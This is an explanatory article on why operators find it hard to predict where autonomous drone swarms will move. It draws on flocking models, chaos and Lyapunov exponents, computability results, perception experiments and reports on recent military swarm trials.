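# Why human operators struggle to predict where autonomous swarms will move, and whether machines can help

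## What it means to project a swarm's movement

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by following local rules and exchanging information with their neighbours, without a central planner directing each one. In military swarms the robots are usually drones. Each drone reacts to its own position and speed, to the drones near it and to its surroundings, and together these reactions produce the movement of the whole group. A swarm scales well and tolerates losses because no single drone matters much. But the operator, who supervises the swarm and can influence or stop it, has no flight plan to consult. To intervene in time, the operator has to judge what the swarm's state will be seconds or minutes later. Researchers who study human performance call this judgement projection.

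### Swarms and their lookalikes

Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems by where the planning happens. Robots in an ordinary team hold explicit goals, form plans and take on different roles. People can't give a swarm its group behaviour as an explicit instruction, and they usually can't address individual robots either. The behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions, although no programmer wrote it into any single robot. Walker also criticises much of the published swarm research for using a central planner or failing to scale to larger numbers of robots.

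Outside the laboratory, people use the word "swarm" even more loosely. In a drone light show, every aircraft follows a path that a choreographer set before take-off. Robert Tollast makes this point in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, and notes that Chinese light shows have fed visions of drone clouds over Taiwan. A mass attack can work the same way. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov calls a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes a large salvo, and adds that drones can follow a synchronised plan without exchanging messages. For that reason he does not count Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 in which 117 drones struck Russian bomber bases, as a swarm, though Tollast calls it "swarm-like". Anyone who has the flight plan for a show or a salvo can look up where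 each drone should be at a given time.

A centrally tasked fleet can be mistaken for a swarm. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes one already in use for carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software computes routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The operator can switch between drones and steers by hand only in the final minutes. The drones otherwise fly themselves, but a computer holds their routes and can show them on the screen. Where every drone has its own pilot, the group's movement can be predicted by asking the pilots what they intend.

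For a swarm there is no file to open and no pilot to ask. Somebody has to work out what the rules will produce.

### The rules and what they produce

The best-known rules come from Craig Reynolds, who wanted to animate flocks of birds for computer graphics. Each member steers away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches its neighbours' velocity (alignment) and moves towards the middle of its neighbours (cohesion). Programmers write the three as one weighted update of velocity. A common form is

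$$v_i(t+\Delta t) = v_i(t) + w_s\,s_i + w_a\,a_i + w_c\,c_i$$

with

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\frac{x_i-x_j}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2},\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}v_j-v_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j-x_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and velocity of drone $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of neighbours it can sense or hear. The terms $s_i$, $a_i$ and $c_i$ are separation, alignment and cohesion, and the weights $w_s$, $w_a$ and $w_c$ set how strongly each one affects the drone's velocity. The drone moves a short distance at its new velocity, and then the calculation repeats, possibly with different neighbours.

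Suppose two drones follow only the alignment rule, with a weight of 0.1. One flies east at 10 metres per second and the other flies north at the same speed. After one step, the first has a velocity of 9 east and 1 north, and the second has a velocity of 1 east and 9 north. After many steps, both fly north-east at about 7 metres per second. Neither drone started with that heading, and it appears nowhere in the program. Two drones' movement is easy to work out by hand, but the task is much harder with thirty drones whose neighbours change and which follow all three rules at once.

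To project a swarm's movement, an operator also needs to know the settings as well as the rules. Walker describes a related model by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, in which each animal has zones of repulsion, orientation and attraction around it. The same model can produce a loose cloud like bees over a nest, a rotating ring, or parallel flight in a looser or tighter formation, depending on the sizes of the zones and the starting conditions.

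Experiments on human prediction mostly concern a few simple behaviours, and Walker's user studies use three. In rendezvous, all robots move towards a common location. In one method, each robot heads for the centre of the smallest circle that encloses it and the neighbours it communicates with, but never moves far enough to break an existing link. Control theorists have proved that this gathers the group even when the links change, provided the robots know where their neighbours are and meet no obstacles. In flocking, the robots match direction and speed, as in Reynolds's rules. In dispersion, they spread out to cover an area. In one scheme, robots are repelled by obstacles and by each other until the forces balance. Walker cites an experiment in which 100 robots spread through a realistic office environment this way and came to rest.

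An operator has to predict a meeting point for rendezvous, a final outline for dispersion and a heading for flocking. The first two behaviours tend to settle, but a flock keeps moving, so an error in its predicted heading puts the estimated position further off the further it flies. An error of five degrees puts the estimate about 87 metres to one side after a kilometre.

### From seeing to projecting

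Projection is the last of the three levels of situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley developed and that researchers now apply well beyond robots. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes her levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting their status into the near future.

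Suppose twelve drones are searching a wood, with a village to the east that they must not fly over. Perception is seeing the twelve markers on a map and noticing that four on the eastern side have turned towards the village while the rest still head north. Comprehension is realising that those four are close enough to the others to turn them too, through alignment and cohesion, so the whole group is starting to turn. Projection is judging that the leading edge will cross the village boundary in about forty seconds. An operator may manage the first two and fail at the third, knowing that the flock is turning but not whether it will finish the turn before it reaches the village.

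Researchers often measure this by freezing a simulation at random moments, questioning the operator, and comparing the answers with the true state. Hussein and Abbass point out that nobody can do this on a real mission, because the questions would interrupt the mission and the right answers are not known in advance.

An operator might also be projecting one robot's path, the swarm state or the mission's result. One robot's path matters if that robot carries an explosive or is heading for a mast. The swarm state is the group's collective properties, such as its centre, outline, density and common heading. The mission's result might be whether the drones will have searched a wood by dusk. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting another. If two drones unexpectedly swap places, forecasts of their paths will be wrong even though the swarm's outline is unchanged. An operator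 could also forecast the outline to the metre and still miss that a gap will open over the clearing where somebody is hiding. Anyone who claims that people cannot predict swarms, or that software can, should therefore specify which kind of projection they mean and how far ahead it looks.

### One person, many drones

Armed forces accept this difficulty because drones take many people to run. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), an Economist article in The Straits Times, reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path. The *Competition document* for a British research programme that began in 2016 gives a lower figure of at least one operator per aircraft and typically two or more. British officials hoped that a swarm of 10 to 20 aircraft would cost less to run and survive better. The need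 is more immediate in Ukraine, where *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit that assigns a single operator to a raid by five bombers amid a manpower shortage. The United States also wants each operator to control more drones. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a Pentagon statement about software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles and reduce the operator's workload.

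Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle have risen. Tollast recalls a 2007 study which predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five, even with perfect autonomy, and he puts the figure today at 100. But predicting how 100 drones will move as they react to each other is a different task from sending them out on routes, and the higher figure does not show that an operator can do it.

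Operators need to predict a swarm's movement because their corrections take time to work. Suppose the swarm in the example of the wood flies at 15 metres per second. The operator needs 6 seconds to notice the turn and choose a response, the order takes 2 seconds to reach all the drones, and the swarm needs 10 seconds to change course. In those 18 seconds, the swarm covers 270 metres, so a correct warning comes too late if the leading edge is already 200 metres from the boundary. A wrong warning is also harmful, because an operator who turns back a swarm that would have stayed clear of the village gives up part of the search unnecessarily.

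The projection gap is the difference between the accuracy and lead time an operator needs from a projection and what the operator achieves. If a task requires projecting 18 seconds ahead and the operator can project only 10 seconds ahead with enough accuracy, the gap is 8 seconds. Giving more orders does not necessarily make up for it. Operators mostly steer a swarm indirectly, by choosing a behaviour, changing a parameter or influencing a few leaders, so they must also project the effect of each order. The swarm may also need time to settle after a command, in which case waiting before giving the next one can improve the result. This finding is known as neglect benevolence.

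### Military swarms in late 2026

Public sources give the number of aircraft in a swarm much more readily than they explain how the aircraft coordinate. In a typical case, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of 8 uncrewed aircraft, and that more trials would follow in 2026 and 2027. Forces News reported that a minister had already told Parliament that the first phase ended in April. Two industrial teams supplied competing versions, one led by BlueBear, a Saab company, and the other by Applied Intuition. Dstl uses the term "collective control", and an Army brigadier defined true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". Both phrases describe how a person commands the group, but they don't specify whether the drones work out their movements among themselves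 or receive them from a ground station. Ministry restrictions prevented Janes from getting further details of Applied Intuition's contract.

Ukrainian drone groups have seen far more combat, and they are small. The figures usually cited come from a Wall Street Journal report, carried in To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, on software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times said he typically flies three drones and that other units have flown as many as eight. The company has tested 25. On a common mission, the operator sets a target zone and gives the command to engage once the drones have spotted an enemy position. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, two bombers follow it, and the software on the drones determines which bomber drops its bombs and when. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces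 using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) adds that the crew shrinks from nine people to three, but it draws on the same report, so all these details come from one officer and the manufacturer.

Analysts disagree about what to call these groups. Tollast told the Journal, according to Firstpost, that they did not yet amount to a full swarm in the strictest sense, and in 2026 he still preferred the term "single operator, multi-platform". Veselov sees elements of real swarm behaviour in the way Swarmer's drones divide up roles and adjust after losses, though he agrees that neither Ukraine nor Russia has autonomous swarms at scale. (Russia's V2U attack drones, which tell each other apart by wing colour, coordinate more simply than Swarmer's.) By Walker's definition, the mission with one scout and two bombers looks closer to an ordinary robot team, because the drones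 have distinct roles and one of them sets the route. This also makes the operator's job easier than the word "swarm" suggests, because projecting the group's movement largely means projecting the scout's. The Economist cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

A much older test involved far more aircraft than the British or Ukrainian ones. In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California, as the US Department of Defense reported in *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office responsible, said in The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro drone swarm* that the drones were not pre-programmed and shared "one distributed brain".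 The swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left, according to the statement in ExecutiveGov's *DoD's Strategic Capabilities Office Demos Perdix Micro-Drones*. This is the strongest claim to decentralisation among the military cases, although it comes from the office that paid for the test. But according to the same statement, every Perdix communicates with every other, which means 5,253 pairs for 103 drones, so the swarm could be leaderless without relying only on local exchanges.

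In November 2026, the US Army held a live-fire event in Germany that included coordinated drone strikes, according to Singsit (2026) in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*. Portal Obronny's *Wyrzutnia roju dronów na bezzałogowej platormie* reports that a ground robot launched 18 drones one after another and that they attacked a target autonomously. The Army did not explain whether the drones exchanged information or carried out tasks prepared in advance, as GSMinfo notes in *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій*. The difference matters greatly to an operator, because prepared tasks can be shown on a screen before launch.

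### Four views of the difficulty

When a group moves by local rules, there are four views of why its movement is hard to project and what to do about it. The first is that the limit lies in the swarm's own dynamics, which can be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until neither people nor machines can predict its path. The second is that the limit lies in the operator, whose perception and attention fail well before the swarm becomes inherently unpredictable. The third is that people project badly, but automated prediction will compensate by running a model of the swarm faster than real time and showing the operator the outcome. The fourth is that engineers should guarantee bounds on where the swarm can go instead of trying to forecast its path.

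## The view that the swarm's own dynamics set the limit

Suppose each drone in a swarm sets its heading to the average of its own and those of all neighbours within 10 metres. One drone and a neighbour close beside it head at 0 degrees, while a third drone heads at 90 degrees. If the third drone is 9.9 metres from the first, it counts as a neighbour, and averaging two forward headings with one sideways heading turns the first drone to 26.6 degrees. If the third drone is 10.1 metres away, the first ignores it and stays at 0 degrees. If the first drone then flies for 30 seconds at 10 metres per second with no further interaction, it ends up about 134 metres further to the side in the first case than in the second, although the third drone's starting distance differed by only 20 centimetres.

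No operator can see a difference of 20 centimetres on a map of a whole wood, and ordinary satellite positioning is not that accurate either. In a real swarm, the drone that turned would then come within range of others and turn them too, or lose neighbours that would have kept it on course. If this example is typical, training the operator or buying a faster computer would improve predictions very little, because the operator and the computer both start from slightly wrong positions and the swarm magnifies the error. The size of the improvement depends on how quickly the error grows.

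### How fast errors grow

Physicists measure this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart. Let $u(t)$ be the tiny difference between two runs at time $t$, counting the position and velocity of every drone. The largest exponent is

$$L=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert u(t)\rVert}{\lVert u(0)\rVert}$$

If $L$ is positive, the system is chaotic, and a small error grows on average in proportion to $e^{Lt}$. Call the error in the first measurement $\delta_0$ and the largest error that the task can tolerate $\Delta$. The forecast horizon is the time at which one grows into the other:

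$$\delta_0\,e^{Lt}=\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as measurement error shrinks. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds $\ln 10/L$, or about $2.3/L$, to the horizon, however good the measurement already was.

Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2018), in *Flocking at the edge of chaos*, calculated exponents for a simulated two-dimensional flock of 512 members with no random disturbance. Each member responds to the $m$ nearest others on the side facing the group's centre, which pull it in or push it away like springs. It also responds to up to $m$ members on the far side, which only push it away when they are too close. The table lists the exponents and the horizons calculated from the formula, allowing an error to grow a hundredfold.

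| Neighbours on each side ($m$) | Largest exponent | Horizon for hundredfold growth | Gain from a tenfold better measurement | Does the group travel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 2.7 | 1.3 | No |
| 2 | 1.42 | 3.2 | 1.6 | No |
| 3 | 0.28 | 16 | 8.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.17 | 27 | 14 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.08 | 58 | 29 | Yes |

The unit of time is how long a member takes to cover the preferred spacing between neighbours at its preferred speed, which is one second for drones 15 metres apart flying at 15 metres per second. The operator in the earlier example of the wood and the village had to project 18 seconds ahead. The prediction horizon is 40 seconds longer than that with an exponent of 0.08, but slightly too short with an exponent of 0.28. With an exponent of 1.72, keeping the error below 100 metres after 18 seconds would require knowing the starting state to within about four trillionths of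 a metre, far less than the width of an atom.

The largest exponents are the strongest evidence for this view, but they occur when $m$ is 1 or 2, where the members mill about and the centre hardly moves. Flocks that travel have much smaller exponents. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty explain the errors by a mechanism similar to the 10-metre threshold. A small displacement carries one member across a dividing line, another member replaces it as a neighbour, and the force on the member between them changes in size and direction. Each replacement matters less when there are more neighbours, as in the threshold example. If ten drones head at 0 degrees and one at 90, the average heading is only 5.7 degrees, and the sideways difference after 30 seconds shrinks from 134 metres to 30.

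The formula gives only a rough horizon. It describes the average growth of very small errors over the long run, and a single threshold crossing can enlarge an error much faster than that. Errors also stop growing eventually, since two forecasts of a swarm that stays together cannot be further apart than the width of the area in which it moves.

### Noise and the Vicsek model

Physicists have studied flocks mostly through a model that the Hungarian physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. It keeps only the alignment rule from Reynolds's three and adds chance. All members move at the same constant speed. At each step, a member takes the average direction of everyone within a fixed radius, itself included, and adds a random turn:

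$$\theta_i(t+1)=\langle\theta(t)\rangle_i+\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\in[-\eta/2,\ \eta/2]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the direction of member $i$, $\langle\theta\rangle_i$ is the average direction over its neighbourhood, and $\eta$ is the strength of the noise in radians. A member copies the average exactly when $\eta=0$ and takes a completely random new direction when $\eta=2\pi$. For drones, the noise could represent gusts, sensor errors and anything else that prevents perfect alignment.

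Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model*, knew of no earlier study of chaos in this model. They simulated a flock and calculated at each step how an extremely small deviation from its path would grow, applying the same random turns to both. The calculation needs a rate of change, which doesn't exist for a member exactly on the sharp edge of the neighbourhood. They therefore let a neighbour's influence fade out across a thin band and narrowed the band until the result stopped changing. Their largest simulations had about two million members.

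Without noise, the exponent was zero. As noise increased, the exponent rose to a small peak near $\eta=2.25$, where the flock stops moving in a common direction, then fell to a minimum at 3.78. Above that, the members scattered like a gas and the exponent climbed steeply to about 0.5 per step at full noise, a rate at which an error grows a hundredfold in about nine steps. Larger flocks were somewhat more chaotic at full noise, but the exponent levelled off at 0.5 as the number of members grew.

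These results give limited support to the idea that chaos defeats prediction. At a noise of 2.25, each member can miss the average direction by up to 64 degrees either way at every step, which would be very poor control for a drone. At low noise, where the flock keeps a common direction, Miranda-Filho and colleagues found little or no exponential growth of errors.

A low exponent doesn't make a swarm predictable, though. Miranda-Filho and colleagues point out that the exponent is zero for a random walk, in which each member adds a random turn to its old direction and ignores everyone else. Two walkers who start almost together and receive identical random turns stay almost together, but nobody can predict where either will be in an hour without knowing the turns in advance. The exponent measures sensitivity to the starting state when the noise is known. A forecaster who doesn't know the noise,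 such as the next gust of wind, faces an additional error, which can ruin a forecast even when the dynamics are not chaotic.

Noise can also make a regular swarm chaotic. In *Scale-free chaos in the 2D harmonically confined Vicsek model*, González-Albaladejo and Bonilla (2023) added a spring-like pull towards a fixed point, because midges hover over markers on the ground rather than flying off together. With 128 members, no noise and a particular strength of pull, the swarm repeated the same motion every 14 steps, so an observer could predict each cycle from the last. With a noise of 0.5, or random turns of up to 14 degrees either way, the swarm became chaotic, with an exponent of about 0.025. At that rate, an error grows a hundredfold in 184 steps, or 44 seconds of midge flight at 0.24 seconds per step.

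Chaos and randomness are hard to tell apart in a record of movements, because both make nearby paths separate. To distinguish them, González-Albaladejo and Bonilla calculated how fast errors of different sizes grow. Chaos produces a roughly constant growth rate over a range of sizes, while noise alone does not. They accepted chaos only if the largest error in this range was at least about three times the smallest.

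González-Albaladejo, Carpio and Bonilla (2023) found in *Scale free chaos in the confined Vicsek flocking model* that, in three dimensions, the exponent rose steadily with noise, from about 0.003 without noise to 0.048 at a noise of 1. These exponents correspond to horizons of roughly 1,500 and 97 steps. At a noise of 1 and above, randomness outweighed the chaos. Reviewing work on midges, Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026) also conclude in *Collective animal motion* that the exponent typically increases with noise in the confined model. In Vicsek's original model, however, it falls as noise rises from 2.25 to 3.78. The relationship between noise and chaos in one model therefore may not hold for a swarm that follows different rules. None of these exponents comes from flying drones.

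### Is there a shortcut?

Chaos limits prediction when measurements are imperfect, but some arguments from the theory of computation suggest that prediction is limited even for a predictor that knows every position exactly.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility from cellular automata, grids of cells that each update by a fixed rule based on the states of the cells around them. Some simple rules produce patterns that nobody has been able to predict without running the rules. As Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of simulation or an equally long calculation. A planet on a simple orbit is the opposite case, because a formula gives its position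 in a thousand years without calculating the positions in between.

The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on a similar idea. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation. This would make a swarm's emergent behaviour hard to foresee by definition. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) argues that irreducibility makes emergence an objective property, not just a matter of an observer's surprise. If emergence were only surprise, better training could remove it, but training cannot teach operators to predict a pattern without simulation when no other method exists.

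Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined irreducibility and proved that no calculation of an irreducible process's $n$th state can be faster than simulating the process. They did not prove that any drone swarm is irreducible. Wolfram's claim that most complex-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments, and *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* argues that nobody can decide in general whether an observed phenomenon has a shorter derivation. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) discusses the claim that even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being with vast powers of calculation, would have to simulate. Whether this is true depends on which formal theories the being may use.

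For an operator, it matters more that irreducibility permits simulation. A swarm of 256 robots contains $256\times255/2=32{,}640$ pairs. Checking the distance between every pair 60 times a second, for 30 seconds of simulated flight, takes $32{,}640\times1{,}800$ checks, or about 59 million. An ordinary computer performs billions of simple operations a second, so it can finish long before the 30 seconds have passed. Checking only drones that are already near each other avoids most of this work. Miranda-Filho and colleagues averaged 30 runs of 200,000 steps with about a million members, so 256 robots are a small case.

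Irreducibility would therefore stop an operator from predicting the swarm's movement with a formula or mental arithmetic, but a machine could still simulate the movement before it happens. Chaos is the more serious obstacle for the machine, because it amplifies errors in the starting positions, which a faster computer does not reduce. Software can run many simulations from slightly different starting positions to show how widely the outcomes vary, but this does not remove the uncertainty.

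### How long a flock takes to settle

Operators could wait out a flock's unpredictable phase if flocks always settled quickly, but *The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (Chazelle, 2009) proves that settling can take an extremely long time. The paper models birds that repeatedly average their velocities with those of all neighbours within a fixed distance. It treats the links between neighbours as a network and measures settling time as the number of steps before this network stops changing for good.

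The answer involves a tower of twos, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before:

$$2\uparrow\uparrow 1=2,\qquad 2\uparrow\uparrow k=2^{\,2\uparrow\uparrow(k-1)}$$

Chazelle proved that a flock of $n$ birds always settles in fewer than $2\uparrow\uparrow(4\log_2 n)$ steps, and that some starting arrangement needs more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\log_2(n/2)$. The notation $2\uparrow\uparrow k$ means a tower of $k$ twos, each the exponent of the one below it. The first four values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has almost 20,000 digits. His proofs assume that $n$ is large, but putting 64 birds into the second formula shows the scale, since it gives that fifth value. At 60 steps a second, that many steps would take far longer than the current age of the universe.

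But the network can keep changing long after the headings have effectively stopped changing. Chazelle's bound on the time by which each bird has an essentially fixed direction is $n^{O(n^3)}$ steps, which is vastly smaller than the tower but still far too large to be useful as a forecast. After that point, flocks can merge but no longer break up. For example, two groups on almost parallel courses may eventually drift within range of each other. A merger that far in the future doesn't matter to an operator who needs to know where a swarm will be in 18 seconds.

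The arrangement behind the lower bound is also very delicate. Chazelle places the birds along a line and gives some of them velocities of $n^{-11}$, measured in neighbourhood radii per step. For 64 birds and a radius of 10 metres, that is about $10^{-19}$ metres per step, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, so any breeze would overwhelm it. Chazelle notes that we can't infer anything about physical birds from the bounds, which only show how strangely the mathematical models behave. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that the network will settle quickly, but it doesn't show that a flock is hard to predict while it is settling.

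### Questions that no program can answer

A stronger limit applies to undecidable questions, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop.

*Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proved a result of this kind for very simple robots. The robots stand on a ring of numbered places. Each one looks at where the others are, computes whether to move one place left or right, and moves. It has no memory of earlier moves, cannot send messages and shares no sense of direction with the others. The number of robots is fixed, but the size of the ring is not. The question is whether a given set of movement rules could ever lead the robots from a safe arrangement into a bad one, such as a collision,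 on a ring of any allowed size.

If the robots act asynchronously, whether they will collide is undecidable. A robot may look, wait while others move, and then act on an outdated view. Sangnier and colleagues designed rules for 42 robots whose positions encode the memory of a simple computer, so that their moves carry out its program one instruction at a time. One robot decides to move at the start but delays. Another moves only if the program stops, and the delayed robot then completes its move and collides with it. A method that could always predict whether they collide would therefore solve the halting problem, and no such method exists.

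The same question becomes decidable if all robots look and move together, or if only some of them act at each step but those that look also move immediately. Every safe arrangement counts as a possible start, so if a long run ends in a collision, the arrangement just before the collision is itself a possible start. A program therefore only has to check whether any safe arrangement leads to a collision in a single step. However, the question of whether the robots are certain to reach a desired arrangement remains undecidable in every mode.

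An operator rarely needs an answer for all rings and all possible rules. The proof shows that no single method works for every case, but it leaves open whether engineers can verify one particular swarm in an area of known size. The proof also covers collisions at any future time, whereas a program can in principle check everything that could happen in the next 30 steps if the swarm has known rules and a finite number of possible arrangements. The difference between the two modes does show that outdated information makes a swarm harder to reason about, and designers have some control over how outdated it gets.

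### Worst cases and ordinary swarms

Chazelle's tower and the 42 robots are both carefully constructed worst cases. A theorem about typical behaviour would be a much better guide, and one exists for a related family of systems. *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2012) examines groups whose members repeatedly move to a weighted average of their neighbours' positions, where each member may have its own rule for who counts as a neighbour.

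In the worst case, these systems are as hard to predict as any described above. Nine members are enough to simulate any computer, so basic questions about their future are undecidable. A system with only four members can be chaotic. Two of them approach a threshold from opposite sides, and the order in which they move determines where a third one jumps. Predicting the third member's position after $t$ steps requires roughly $t$ binary digits of accuracy in the starting positions, so each extra step requires measurements twice as accurate. Systems of this type have no positive Lyapunov exponents, and their chaos comes entirely from the thresholds. A non-positive exponent therefore does not rule out the kind of problem in the 10-metre example.

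Chazelle then shifted all the thresholds once, at random, by an arbitrarily small amount. He also added a rule that when two members agree almost perfectly, tiny differences between them don't change whether they influence each other. Under these conditions, the system almost surely settles into a repeating cycle or comes to rest, approaching that state exponentially fast. If influence is always mutual, it comes to rest. The chaotic and computer-like cases still exist, but a system with slightly random thresholds has practically no chance of being one of them.

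This considerably weakens the argument from worst cases, but it does not rule out chaos in drone swarms. The cycle can be too long for anyone to notice the repetition. The theorem also covers only members that move to a point among their neighbours, whereas a drone following Reynolds's separation rule steers away from them. And Chazelle disturbed the thresholds only once, before the start, while wind disturbs a drone throughout its flight. In the simulations of confined swarms, continuing noise could have the opposite effect and turn a regular cycle into chaos.

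Engineers, unlike midges and starlings, can choose the rules their swarm follows. They can let each drone average over more neighbours, fade out a neighbour's influence gradually, require a clear change in distance before a link switches on or off, and synchronise updates. The exponents in the table suggest that averaging over more neighbours could lengthen the horizon considerably, at least in a flock like Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's. The other changes remove specific causes of trouble in the proofs, but none guarantees a predictable swarm. Miranda-Filho and colleagues still found chaos after smoothing the edge of the neighbourhood.

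### Chaotic members in a steady group

Even where individual paths are chaotic, the group's motion may not be. In Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's flock with $m=5$, the largest exponent is positive, so errors in the members' states grow. Yet the group's centre moves at 99.7 per cent of the preferred speed, varying by only about 0.2 percentage points. Members change places as the flock travels, so an operator can easily predict how fast the group will advance but will struggle to predict which drone will be at the front.

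Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells in cellular automata into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and searched for a simpler rule that governs the summaries. The rule had to be exact, so that summarising the start and running the simpler rule gave the same result as running the full automaton and summarising the end. They found such rules even for some automata that can simulate any computer. A system can therefore be predictable in outline even if its detailed behaviour is irreducible. But they accepted any summary that worked, useful or not. A swarm might have a summary that is easy to predict but can't be used to tell whether a drone will cross the village boundary.

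The average motion of a swarm can also be irregular. With $m=3$, the centre of Bhattacharya and Chakraborty's flock moves at a nearly constant speed but along a winding path, so an operator could not tell from the speed alone where the flock is going. In the confined three-dimensional model, González-Albaladejo and colleagues detected chaos in the movement of the centre. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo report that the centres of midge swarms in the laboratory also move in a disordered way. Delays can have a similar effect, and drones that exchange data by radio always have some delay. *Intermittent Flocking and Fractal Collective Order Induced by Time-Varying Delays* (2026) reports that when members of a simulated flock reacted with a constant delay, the whole group fluctuated rapidly between strong and weak order. The paper likens this to collective chaos, in which fluctuations do not average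 out however many members the group has.

The consequences depend on what the swarm is doing. If a swarm circles a fixed point and its centre wanders chaotically within 100 metres of it, forecasts of the centre's exact position soon become worthless. It can still be forecast to stay within those 100 metres, which may be all that people in a village a kilometre away need to know. The most orderly case in the table, a travelling flock, has a horizon of 58 seconds, more than three times the 18 seconds the operator needed. An operator who cannot predict where such a flock will be in 18 seconds is failing well before chaos would make the task impossible.

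## The view that the operator's perception and workload set the limit

If operators' predictions fail well before chaos sets in, better displays, training and timing could make prediction much easier without changing the swarm's rules. How much they could help depends on how people see and follow moving groups.

### Four drones out of a hundred

People are good at predicting where a single moving object will go. *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, a Mobility Engineering Technology brief on research for the US Army's Soldier Center, summarises earlier experiments in which people accurately followed one object along straight lines, arcs and waves, and could predict where it would be after it passed behind something. One suggested explanation is that the visual system stores the object's speed before it disappears and keeps updating its position at that speed.

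According to the same brief, a person can track about three to five objects at once. The number varies with the individual, the objects' speed, the complexity of the scene and the observer's movement. Psychologists think team sports, video games and military work can affect it too.

An operator who can track four drones covers a third of the twelve that were searching the wood, but only 4 per cent of a swarm of 100. Suppose four drones start a turn while the operator is tracking four chosen at random. The chance that the operator is tracking none of the turning drones is about 14 per cent with twelve drones and about 85 per cent with 100. Training that raised the operator's capacity from four to five would lower the 85 per cent only to 81 per cent. Real operators don't choose at random, and a sudden turn may catch the eye, but nobody could train a person to track 100 drones one by one.

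### Seeing the crowd as one thing

People tend to see a group of more than three or four members as a single thing, and can quickly estimate its average colour, size, direction or motion. Psychologists call this ensemble perception. It gives an operator a rough reading of the swarm's state, such as its centre and common heading, but little information about any one drone. Mobility Engineering Technology cautions that most of the experiments briefly showed people still images, whereas a swarm moves, and that tracking gets worse when the spacing between objects shifts.

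Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested how well people can pick out a moving pattern. The details are in Walker's dissertation. He recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In each video some of the robots followed the rules for rendezvous, flocking or dispersion while the rest moved at random. The first video of each behaviour had 50 per cent random robots. After a correct answer at noise level $e_0$, the next video of that behaviour had

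$$e_1=\frac{100+e_0}{2}$$

and after a wrong answer it had $(50+e_0)/2$. Somebody who kept answering correctly would therefore see 50, 75, 87.5 and then 93.75 per cent noise.

On average, participants could still name the behaviour correctly when 85.38 per cent of the 2,048 robots were moving at random and only about 300 were following the rules. Rendezvous was significantly easier to recognise than the other two behaviours. Several participants said they had deliberately unfocused their eyes and waited for a pattern to appear, as one would expect if they were relying on ensemble perception and not following individual robots.

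The figure probably overstates the participants' ability a little. Walker also included videos in which every robot moved at random, and participants identified these correctly less often than any of the three behaviours. So people sometimes saw a pattern that wasn't there, and at high noise some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses. An operator who makes the same mistake might order the swarm to correct a turn it wasn't making.

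Participants who took longer to answer recognised flocks through more noise, and viewing time accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation between them. There was no such relationship for dispersion, and the one for rendezvous narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants chose when to answer, so the careful ones may simply have been better at the task. But Walker's explanation is plausible: a flock needs time to settle on a common direction, so the first seconds of a video contain little to recognise, whereas robots that are gathering or spreading out can be recognised at once.

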